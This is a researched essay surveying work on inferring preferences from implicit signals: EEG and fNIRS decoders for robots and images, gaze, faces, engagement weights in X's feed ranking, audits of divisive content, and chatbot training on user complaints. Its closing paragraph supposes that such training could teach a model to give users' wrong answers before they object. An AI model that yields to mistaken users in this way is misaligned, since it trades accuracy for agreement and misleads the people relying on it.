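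*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) gave reward models eye movements that a program had predicted from the text, rather than recordings of real readers, and reports that the models became over 10% more accurate on existing ratings. The predictions may help because they draw on earlier experiments on how people read. But the program would predict the same eye movements for two readers with opposite tastes, so its predictions aren't an implicit signal from either of them.

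### Error signals and a robot arm

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. Researchers can detect it with electrodes on the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. If the decoder estimates that the probability of an error response is *p*, the robot receives

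*r* = 1 − *p*.

A movement with a 20% chance of looking like an error therefore gets a reward of 0.8. Kim added this reward to the ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

Late in training, the robot succeeded 39% of the time. It never succeeded with only the ordinary, sparse rewards, and it succeeded 54% of the time with rewards that Kim had engineered to guide it along an ideal path.

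To train the simulated arm, Kim replayed EEG recordings from an earlier experiment in which 12 people watched a different robot. This feedback is meaningful only if an error response arrives when the arm does something wrong. Kim's thesis gives no rule for matching recordings to movements, and neither does the conference version, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. In a companion paper, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) write only that they streamed the recordings sequentially.

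If the recordings played in order, the feedback was unrelated to the arm's movements. Suppose *p* averaged 0.3 whatever the arm did. Every movement would then receive an average bonus of 0.7, so the bonus would not favor one movement over another. Something else would have to explain the improvement, such as random rewards making the robot explore more. If Kim instead played an error recording whenever the arm strayed from the ideal path, the simulator could already identify the wrong movements, and the EEG could only add noise. Training the robot on shuffled recordings would be a good way to tell these possibilities apart.

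The companion results are less impressive. Brain feedback raised the success rate of the robot with sparse rewards from 22% to 37% at a moderate weight, but lowered it to 14% at the highest weight. In the thesis, the highest weight worked best. The two experiments used different formulas and lengths of training, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Some of these differences may also be noise, because success varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

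The labels in the EEG data recorded whether the original robot had made an error, as the experimenters defined it. The watchers presumably agreed in most cases. But Kim's stated aim was to teach the arm unspoken preferences, such as keeping well away from obstacles, and these labels can't show whether the watchers had them.

### Blood flow and near-optimal play

Another technique, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow. Its signal lags by several seconds, but it tolerates movement better than EEG. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used fNIRS to record 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm and two video games, Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird. In some of the attempts that people only watched, the researchers made the player switch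 to bad moves partway through.

The decoders used blood flow to classify how well the player was doing. Their average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 67% for two levels of performance and 46% for three. Guessing would give scores of 50% and 33%.

On people whose data the decoder had not learned from, the scores for two levels fell to between 44% and 54%, no better than guessing. Calibrating the decoder with some of each new person's data raised them to between 52% and 57%.

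Even the 67% may be too high. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of about five to seven seconds that started every one or two seconds, so neighboring windows shared most of their signal. If they assigned windows to training and testing at random, they tested the decoder on near-copies of its training data. This could also help explain why it did so much worse on new people.

The researchers labeled the recordings by comparing each move with the moves of ten near-optimal programs, not by asking participants how well they thought the player was doing. Someone who enjoyed watching the bird crash got the same label as someone who was annoyed by it. When participants were playing, the labels described their own moves, so the decoder may have detected effort or frustration as much as any judgment. Some participants also called watching the games "boring", so they may not have been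 evaluating what they saw.

In a later study, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated arm. Their design avoids the matching problem in Kim's work because each recording stays paired with the movement the person was watching or making at the time.

They tried adding the decoder's output at different points in the learning process. Adding it to the reward had little effect, but adding it to the robot's Q-values (its estimates of how much future reward each movement would bring) made the robot learn faster, especially early in training.

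The benefit shrank when the researchers added noise to the decoder's output, and they conclude that the benefit came from the neural signal. The experiment shows that the output mattered. But the decoder had learned from all the available participants to reproduce labels based on near-optimal play. Those labels are useful to a robot even without brain data, and the robot might have learned even faster from them directly. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are "not guaranteed to reflect the participant's true judgment".

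### Choosing pictures by EEG

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, used participants' own ratings to label their EEG recordings. Ten participants each rated 130 AI-generated pictures as satisfying or unsatisfying, twice in a row for each picture, and the researchers discarded trials in which the two ratings differed. The best decoder classified 80.7% of the remaining examples correctly.

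This is the strongest decoding result among the brain studies, and it concerns people's own opinions. But the test was easier than real use would be. The researchers discarded inconsistent ratings, which removed many of the cases where people were unsure. They also balanced liked and disliked pictures, whereas users of a good image generator are mostly satisfied. If someone likes 90 pictures out of 100, a decoder that is right 80% of the time on both kinds will flag 8 of the 10 disliked pictures and 18 of the 90 liked ones, so most of the pictures it flags will be ones the person likes.

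The system is meant for people who have lost speech or movement, for example because of ALS. Even a mediocre signal could be valuable for them because they may otherwise have none. However, all ten participants were healthy. The decoder learned from the two seconds of brain activity that ended 0.3 seconds before they pressed a button, and someone who can't press a button can't provide that marker.

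Zhang and colleagues also used the decoder to improve pictures. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, an AI model looked at the picture and rewrote the prompt, and the generator made a new picture, up to five times. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of pictures that users found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. The share also rose for the other six generators tested.

The paper compares the final pictures only with the first ones. No comparison group received the same rewriting without EEG, so it isn't clear how much the brain signal contributed. The decoder alone could explain most of the improvement. If rewriting achieved nothing and every new picture had the same 65% chance of satisfying the user, a decoder that is right 80% of the time would correctly accept 0.65 × 0.8 = 52% of pictures and wrongly accept 0.35 × 0.2 = 7%, so about 88% of the accepted pictures would be satisfactory.

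But the brain data could also have contributed very little. One prompt was for seven ice cubes and three coins, and a model with access to the picture can count the coins without brain data. A fair test would compare these results with those from the same model deciding when to stop without brain data.

### Faces

Faces are much easier to record than brain activity. Arakawa and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, treated a happy expression as a positive reward for a learning agent and an unhappy one as negative. Cui and colleagues (2021), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a more flexible method. They trained a decoder to predict how well a task was going from the reactions of people watching an agent perform it. The labels came from the task, much as they came from near-optimal play in the blood-flow experiments.

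A fixed rule such as "smiling means approval" is hard to defend. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on how people's faces move when they feel emotions such as anger, fear and happiness. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but how they express these emotions varies substantially between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. Similar expressions can also accompany different emotions.

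People also scowl when they concentrate. If an assistant took a scowl as displeasure, it would stop recommending articles that make our reader concentrate. A decoder calibrated to one person might avoid this, but someone would have to find out what that person's scowls mean, most likely by asking.

Much commercial emotion-recognition software learns from photographs that observers have labeled. High accuracy then means that the software's output matches the observers' labels, which may be wrong about what the person in the photograph felt.

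### Whether brain data add to what people report

A brain scan is expensive, so it is worth using only if it predicts something that asking a question would not. The economists Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014) made an important start in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* by measuring people's brain responses to foods while they weren't choosing anything, then using those responses to predict their later choices. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the method was feasible, including for foods and groups of people that the model had not learned from. This could help where choices are unavailable, although simply asking people about the foods might often work as well.

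The best evidence that brain data can beat other measures comes from *neuroforecasting*, which uses brain activity in a small group to predict how a large market will behave. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, people in a scanner decided which real crowdfunding projects to fund. Their individual decisions were predicted by activity in the nucleus accumbens, which responds when people anticipate a reward, and in the medial prefrontal cortex. Nucleus accumbens activity also forecast which projects would reach their funding goals online weeks later, while medial prefrontal activity and the participants' own decisions did not.

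Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) extended this in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*. They found that the accuracy of forecasts based on people's behavior depended on how well those people represented the market, while forecasts based on their brain activity stayed accurate more reliably when the sample was unrepresentative.

A likely explanation is that initial excitement is widely shared, while the later steps of a decision are more personal. One participant may find a film project thrilling but refuse to fund it because she dislikes the director. Her excitement is a better guide to the market than her refusal, but the refusal matters more for an assistant that serves only her. Neuroforecasting works partly by leaving out such personal considerations, so its success is weak support for using brain signals to learn what one person wants.

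Brain data have not always been as useful as people's reports for predicting individual choices. *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression* describes an experiment in which people looked at faces in a scanner and later attended a speed-dating event. What they had said about the faces predicted whom they chose. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, did not, either alone or combined with the reports. This one negative result doesn't rule out a small contribution from brain data, but it concerns the kind of personal choice an assistant would need to predict.

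### What brain activity means

Even reliable activity in a brain region may have several explanations. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack examined *reverse inference*, the practice of inferring a person's mental state from activity in a brain region. The inference is weaker the more that other mental states also activate the region.

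Poldrack's example was Broca's area, which is famous for its role in language. In a database of published experiments, the area was active in about 19% of comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that did not. If language and non-language tasks are equally likely to begin with, activity there raises the probability that someone is processing language to

0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08) = about 70%.

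That is some evidence, but much less than the area's reputation suggests.

The problem affects one of the more promising uses of brain data, learning how people decide and not just what they do. A brain signal for self-control would help show whether the canteen customer loves cake or is giving in to temptation, and researchers have interpreted activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, as that signal. *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* instead attributes the activity to the ordinary process of weighing evidence. This explanation predicts more activity for healthy choices when taste and health conflict, but not when they agree. If it is right, an assistant that took the activity as a sign of self-control could mistake a close decision for resisted temptation.

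Where a preference shows up in the brain also seems to depend on how researchers measure it. In *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, people chose between combinations of two milkshakes. Activity in the ventral striatum, the midbrain and the orbitofrontal cortex followed the preferences their choices revealed. When the same people bid for the milkshakes, their bids correlated with activity in other areas, although their bids and choices indicated the same preferences. A decoder trained on brain activity during choices might therefore fail during bidding, even when the preference is the same.

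Modern decoders use patterns across many electrodes or regions, and researchers can test how accurate the decoders are. This improves on guessing from a single region, but the measured accuracy applies only to the situations and labels tested. Zhang and colleagues' decoder can distinguish satisfying pictures from unsatisfying ones in their laboratory, but it might confuse dissatisfaction with surprise or fatigue elsewhere.

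### Legal limits

Lawmakers have started to restrict the use of these signals. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which include physical and behavioral characteristics, and it lists satisfaction as an example of an emotion. An employer who used an EEG decoder to check whether staff were satisfied with an AI assistant would therefore probably break the law.

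It is less clear whether the ban covers mouse movements. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can cover inferring emotions from how someone types, but not from what they write. Mouse movements seem closer to typing rhythm, but preferring one answer to another is not obviously an emotion. Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The detailed duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

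Other laws regulate the data rather than the inference. By the end of 2025, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut had extended privacy laws to neural data. California's law covers information obtained by measuring the nervous system, but not information a company infers from non-neural sources, so it protects an EEG recording but not a guess about someone's mental state based on their clicks. Colorado's law covers neural data used to identify people, which may leave out data that a decoder uses only to estimate what they like.

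Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data that one of its headsets had collected from a former senator.

### Circular labels

People worry about mental privacy because decoders might reveal things they have chosen not to say. Researchers who think implicit signals could correct stated judgments are interested in decoders for the same reason. But most existing decoders could not be shown to do this, because of where their labels come from.

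| Experiment | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| Mouse and gaze while reading chatbot answers | The same people's stated preferences |
| Gaze while choosing pictures | The same people's key presses |
| EEG while viewing AI-generated pictures | The same people's ratings |
| EEG while watching a robot | Whether the experimenters counted an error |
| Blood flow while watching or playing | Distance from near-optimal play |

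In the first three experiments, the researchers count every disagreement between the decoder and the person as the decoder's mistake. If our reader gives a serious article five stars out of a sense of duty and the decoder correctly detects boredom, the decoder's score goes down. If this happens often, further training will teach the decoder to predict five stars for serious articles that bore the reader. A decoder trained this way can save people the trouble of rating, but it learns any bias in their ratings that the signal can predict.

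It can do better with random errors. Suppose people's ratings match their considered judgments 80% of the time, and a decoder matches those judgments 68% of the time. If the two make mistakes independently, the decoder will agree with only

0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 61%

of the ratings. So the 61% that Chang and colleagues reached without selecting features could understate how much the mouse and eyes reveal. But this depends on the errors being independent. By the same arithmetic, the last glance before a key press, which agreed with 76% of choices, would match people's considered judgments 93% of the time. That is hard to believe, because someone who is about to press the wrong key is probably looking at the wrong picture.

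The two experiments with experimenters' labels have a different problem. Their data don't include the participants' opinions. If a participant thought the robot's "error" was a sensible detour, the decoder would still learn to classify it as an error. Such a decoder may help a robot complete a task its designers have already defined, but the designers can't use it to find out whether they defined the task badly.

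To find out whether a signal corrects what people say, researchers need to compare both with a third measure. The speed-dating study tested how well reports and brain activity predicted later choices. For our news reader, a researcher could record star ratings and brain activity in the evening, then ask a week later, after the reader has had time to think, which articles were worth reading. If the brain activity predicted those answers better than the stars alone did, it would have revealed something the reader had not said that evening.

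## Recommender systems trained on clicks and viewing time

The largest trial of implicit signals so far has been on social media and video sites. Their recommender systems choose what each person sees next, mostly by predicting how that person will respond. The systems learn from their users instead of from paid raters, and users don't have to wear headsets.

Recommender systems trained on engagement are an imperfect test of learning from implicit signals, because engagement includes likes, which are stated judgments, as well as clicks and viewing time. Replies are harder to classify because people write them for each other, not for the company.

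### How a feed ranks posts

A typical system predicts how likely a user is to take each of many actions on a post. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + …

X, formerly Twitter, has published the weights its recommender system uses. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the code X released in August 2026, the system makes about sixty predictions per post and gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, according to Social Media Today.

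Suppose the system has to rank a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's political insult. For simplicity, only likes and replies count in this example, and a like has a weight of 0.5 in both years.

| | Photo | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Score with the 2023 reply weight | 0.15 + 0.135 = 0.285 | 0.025 + 0.405 = **0.430** |
| Score with the 2026 reply weight | 0.15 + 0.05 = **0.200** | 0.025 + 0.15 = 0.175 |

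The insult comes first with the old weight and the photo with the new one, although the predictions about the user are the same.

Viewing time could reverse the order again. In 2023 Twitter appeared to ignore how long people paused on a post while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed this, because people stare at things they would never choose to share. The 2026 code adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second the system expects someone to look at it. Taken at face value, this weight means that seven extra expected seconds on the insult would add 0.028 and put it back on top.

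Negative weights are large because the actions they apply to are rare. A 0.1% chance that the user will report the insult takes 0.234 off its score, which is more than the whole score with the 2026 weights. The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Some people therefore were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes (234 / 0.5 = 468).

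Someone at the company has to choose the weights. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, and reports no consensus on how to find the weights that best keep users coming back. Companies can test only a few combinations in long experiments, and differences between users distort estimates from ordinary usage data.

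### What engagement predicts

Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform. In a 2020 experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues, users switched to a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the normal rankings also depend on things like the quality of posts.

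Return visits seem to be better evidence of value than clicks, since people can decide whether to come back when no headline is in front of them. A change can also raise one and lower the other. In 2012 YouTube began to optimize for viewing time as well as clicks, and reported fewer clicks at first but better retention in the long run. Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, which would have suggested that people wanted clickbait if the test had ended there, but after two years they were less active than other users.

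People can also return out of habit or because their friends are there, so retention alone doesn't show whether they are glad they use the platform.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users who installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

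The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the algorithm's average tweet at about the 68th percentile of the chronological tweets, and a difference of 0.06 would put it at only about the 52nd.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
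| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the dispute about signals. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, so engagement was a somewhat useful guide to what they said they wanted. But the chronological feed is a weak baseline because it doesn't select for better tweets, and the algorithm did worse than that feed on political tweets.

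The survey may have influenced this result, because asking people how each tweet made them feel could have made them more critical of angry tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The findings about the tweets themselves seem more reliable, because GPT-4 gave broadly similar answers when the researchers asked it the same questions.

#### Ranking by what people say they want

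Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the algorithm's feed.

The feed also had a drawback. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

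These results are some evidence against the common objection that survey answers are aspirational. If participants had only wanted to sound fair-minded, they would presumably have rejected insults to their opponents too. They seem to have reported their preferences fairly honestly, including some that were one-sided.

A platform may be able to rank by users' stated judgments without showing them more tweets from their own side. Many tweets tied, because people could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no". When the researchers broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without that increase. However, this adds the researchers' judgment to the users' judgments. The study was also a simulation with twenty tweets per person, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so it can't show how people would write or behave if a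 platform ranked this way for a year.

#### Replying to what one rejects

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests how engagement could mislead a system about politics. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 Americans in late 2024 and compared the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values participants said they held.

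Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's algorithm promoted among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

The posts people liked and reposted fit their values, but the posts they replied to fit much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). People may reply to argue, and the algorithm may then show them more posts like the ones they argued with. In the 2023 code, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

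This explanation is plausible but poorly tested, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. The data on participants' own engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement was replies, which would be about 65. People can also hold a value without wanting to read about it, as when someone who cares deeply about nature prefers to see jokes.

### Two selves and one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform could harm its users even if its only goal were to make them happy. Their example is a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

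In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every item, the impulsive self continues with probability *p*, whatever the reflective self wants. The reflective self can decide whether to leave only when the impulsive self loses interest.

The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − *q* after each one. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected number of items viewed, *T*, and the expected net value to the reflective self, *S*, are

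*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wants. The second covers the items the user views after that self is done, each of which brings it no benefit and a loss of *W*. If *S* would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items on average and gains 0.5 from each.

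| Pull on the impulsive self (*p*) | Items viewed | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

If a platform steadily made its content harder to put down, sessions would lengthen from five items to seven, and then the user would quit the platform without warning. The platform could also reach seven items by offering content that stays interesting for longer. With *q* = 6/7 and no impulsive viewing, the user views seven items and gains 3.5, which is seven times the gain from a seven-item session prolonged by impulsive viewing.

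More tempting content can benefit the user if it is also better. If *v* rises by 0.8*p*, for example, raising *p* from 0 to 1/2 increases the user's gain from 2.5 to 3.5. Raising *p* to 3/4 lengthens the session from six items to eight but reduces the gain to 2.5. So longer sessions can accompany larger gains up to a point, after which the gains shrink.

The model assumes that the reflective self is right, but Bernheim and Rangel's framework requires outside evidence for that. It also assumes that users can predict how much they will gain from a visit. Someone who always wrongly expects to watch only one video would keep coming back, so the platform would not even have their departure as a sign of the problem.

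### Use that people would rather avoid

Two economic experiments have tried to measure how much social media use is unwanted. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied how roughly 2,000 American adults used six major platforms in 2020. The researchers paid some participants to cut down temporarily and let some set limits on their future screen time.

Participants who had been paid to cut back still used social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The option to set limits also reduced use substantially, though people whose choices already matched their plans would have little reason to set them. From these results and a model of habits and self-control, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems.

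The 31% depends partly on the model's assumption that the plan someone makes in advance is their true preference. Participants also made these choices in 2020, during the pandemic, when many had fewer other things to do.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied a different problem that would exist even if everyone had perfect self-control. In experiments with more than 1,000 US college students, they measured how much money participants would need to receive, or would pay, for different groups to lose access to TikTok or Instagram. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives these average values for four weeks of TikTok.

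| Situation | Average value of access |
|---|---|
| Everyone else stays on the platform | $55 |
| Fewer other people stay | $39 |
| Whole campus loses access, current users' answers | −$24 |
| The same, including nonusers' answers | −$43 |

A negative value means people would pay to have the platform switched off. The average user therefore wanted $55 to quit individually, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. Students most often said they used the platform because they feared missing out.

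A system that observed these students one at a time would infer that they value TikTok. It would be right about each student's choice given what everyone else does, but wrong about whether they want the platform to exist. This illustrates Manski's argument that private choices are weak evidence of what people want for society.

The dollar figures may be less reliable than they appear. Getting a whole campus to log off would be difficult, so some students may have doubted that their answers would have any effect, and it is easier to offer money for something that will probably never happen. Students on one campus are also unusually likely to do what their friends do.

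Neither experiment isolates the effect of ranking. People might overuse a chronological feed too, and a perfect ranking wouldn't stop someone from fearing missing out. The experiments do show that time spent and willingness to stay are poor measures of welfare.

### Calibrating clicks with a rare signal

If clicks are plentiful but ambiguous, a company could use a clearer signal to interpret them. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, with millions of users' responses to Twitter notifications. They treated whether a user values a notification as a yes-or-no variable that no one observes. They assumed that people never click "See less often" on something they value.

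As a simplified example, suppose half of all notifications are unwanted, and people click "See less often" on 1% of all notifications but never on wanted ones. They must then click it on 2% of unwanted ones. If they click it on only 0.1% of the notifications they retweet, then 0.1 / 2 = 5% of those are unwanted and 95% are wanted. The method can therefore use rare clicks to estimate how often a retweeted notification is wanted, even when the person retweeting never clicks the button.

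This calculation assumes that people who retweet an unwanted notification are as likely to click "See less often" as people who don't retweet it. The equivalent assumption for opening a notification is far from true, because people open notifications to find out what they are and only then reject them. If they click "See less often" on 3% of the notifications they open, the same calculation gives an unwanted share of 150%.

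The researchers' simplest model had this problem, giving impossible negative probabilities for almost every behavior. They then accounted for actions that require others, such as replying to a tweet, which requires opening it first. Finally, they let opening or clicking affect the chance of pressing the button. The table shows the estimated chance that someone values a notification, given what that person did with it.

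| Behavior | Before the last change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 32% | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Followed a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

The final figures look sensible, but Milli, Belli and Hardt chose the final model partly for that reason. Adding one assumption changed the estimated value of a 12-second stay from 25% to 95%. The estimates also rely on rough guesses, including that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. The researchers acknowledge this and say a full test would include checking the estimates against surveys.

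Such a check might find that the 93% for replies is too high. Someone who replies angrily to an insult may never press "See less often", so the method would count the reply as a sign of value. The method also can't detect a preference that people express only later. Our news reader enjoys the gossip in the evening and has no reason to press the button then, even if they wish the next morning that they had read something else.

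### Surveys, buttons and recent trials

Companies can also survey users about individual posts, as five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop did, with questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time. They ask a small random sample of users, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Random sampling helps keep the small share of users who produce most clicks and likes from dominating the data, but people can still ignore the survey.

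The predictions are weak: one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which explains about 4% of the variation. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. People tend to give a four or five on five-point scales, so YouTube has used options that run from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen for that reason will partly confirm what the company already believes.

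Even so, surveys can improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts using predictions of how users would answer a "worth your time" survey, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Buttons for adjusting a feed show what users want more clearly than clicks do, but few people use them. Most platforms said that at most a few percent of users adjust what they see, other than by following accounts. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Leaving the settings unchanged is therefore poor evidence that people like their feed as it is.

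X gives one of these buttons, "not interested", a large negative weight. Mick, who follows each release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that this weight went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" went from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. X has also started to label posts that fish for replies, and says that it doesn't count predicted replies when it ranks them. Once people know that a signal brings attention, they start producing it on purpose, which makes it less informative.

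Researchers have begun to test alternatives on real feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month trial that compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a ranking that demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly. The last of these reduced exposure to toxic content, and in weekly surveys people reported enjoying the platform about as much. Milli and colleagues cite a similar result by Piccardi and colleagues, who moved politically hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds and found that these users liked and shared posts as much as before.

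ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes another browser-extension experiment, in which toxic content increased engagement. This result is less encouraging for companies that earn money from attention. The results may differ because the studies removed different posts or counted different kinds of engagement.

These trials also don't show that stated judgments make a better target, since the researchers decided which posts to demote. To show that, a platform would have to rank one group's feed by engagement and another's by predicted survey answers, then ask both groups months later whether the time had been well spent. The effect might be hard to detect, because even large changes to ranking have usually moved broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

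Some workshop participants hoped that an AI assistant would let people describe in their own words what they want to see. Others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

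## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Chatbot users often comment on the chatbot's last answer, so conversation logs contain complaints and thanks as well as the kind of silent behavior that recommender systems learn from.

| What the user does | Kind of signal | How developers can train on it | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains or corrects | Stated judgment that nobody requested | Treat the answer as worse than a rewritten one | Whether other users would want the same change |
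| Rephrases the request | Implicit | Treat it like a complaint | Whether the answer or the request was at fault |
| Copies the answer | Implicit | Count the answer as liked | What not copying means |
| Edits a draft | Implicit | Treat the edited text as better | Which changes mattered |
| Leaves the chat | Implicit | Train a model to predict it | Whether the user was satisfied or gave up |
| Taps a heart or a thumb | Stated judgment | Train a reward model to predict taps | What pleased or annoyed the user |

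### Turning complaints into training data

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built one of the first training sets of this kind from 148,715 conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4 checked each user message for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks or a request for a revision. About 9% of the conversations contained dissatisfaction and 4% satisfaction. GPT-4 then summarized what the user seemed to want, such as short and direct answers, and wrote a new answer using that summary as an instruction. In training, the new answer counted as better than the one the user had complained about.

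The results are hard to interpret because users rejected the old answer in each pair but never saw the new one. Training on these pairs raised the score of Phi 3, a small model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on a benchmark where an AI judge compares answers. But pairs that GPT-4 wrote and ranked without user feedback raised it to 32.5%, so most of the gain probably came from imitating GPT-4. When models wrote their own training answers, the user feedback gave three small models an advantage of 1.3 to 4.3 points.

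Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to do without both the labels and the rewriting. Their method looks at every token (a word or part of a word) in the chatbot's answer and compares how likely the model finds it with and without the user's next message in the prompt:

*A* = log(probability with the next message / probability without it).

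In one example, a user asks whether water is wet, wanting only a "yes" or "no", and objects when the chatbot replies with a full sentence that begins with "yes". Once the prompt includes the objection, "yes" is still a likely start, but the rest of the sentence is unlikely. If the objection lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, *A* is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely in future.

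Training on 14,000 real conversations improved Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on every benchmark tested, though usually by less than three points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight points on one benchmark but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. The method relies on how the model already responds to objections. If a model gives in when users wrongly insist that it made a mistake, this training would presumably teach it to give the users' wrong answer before they object.

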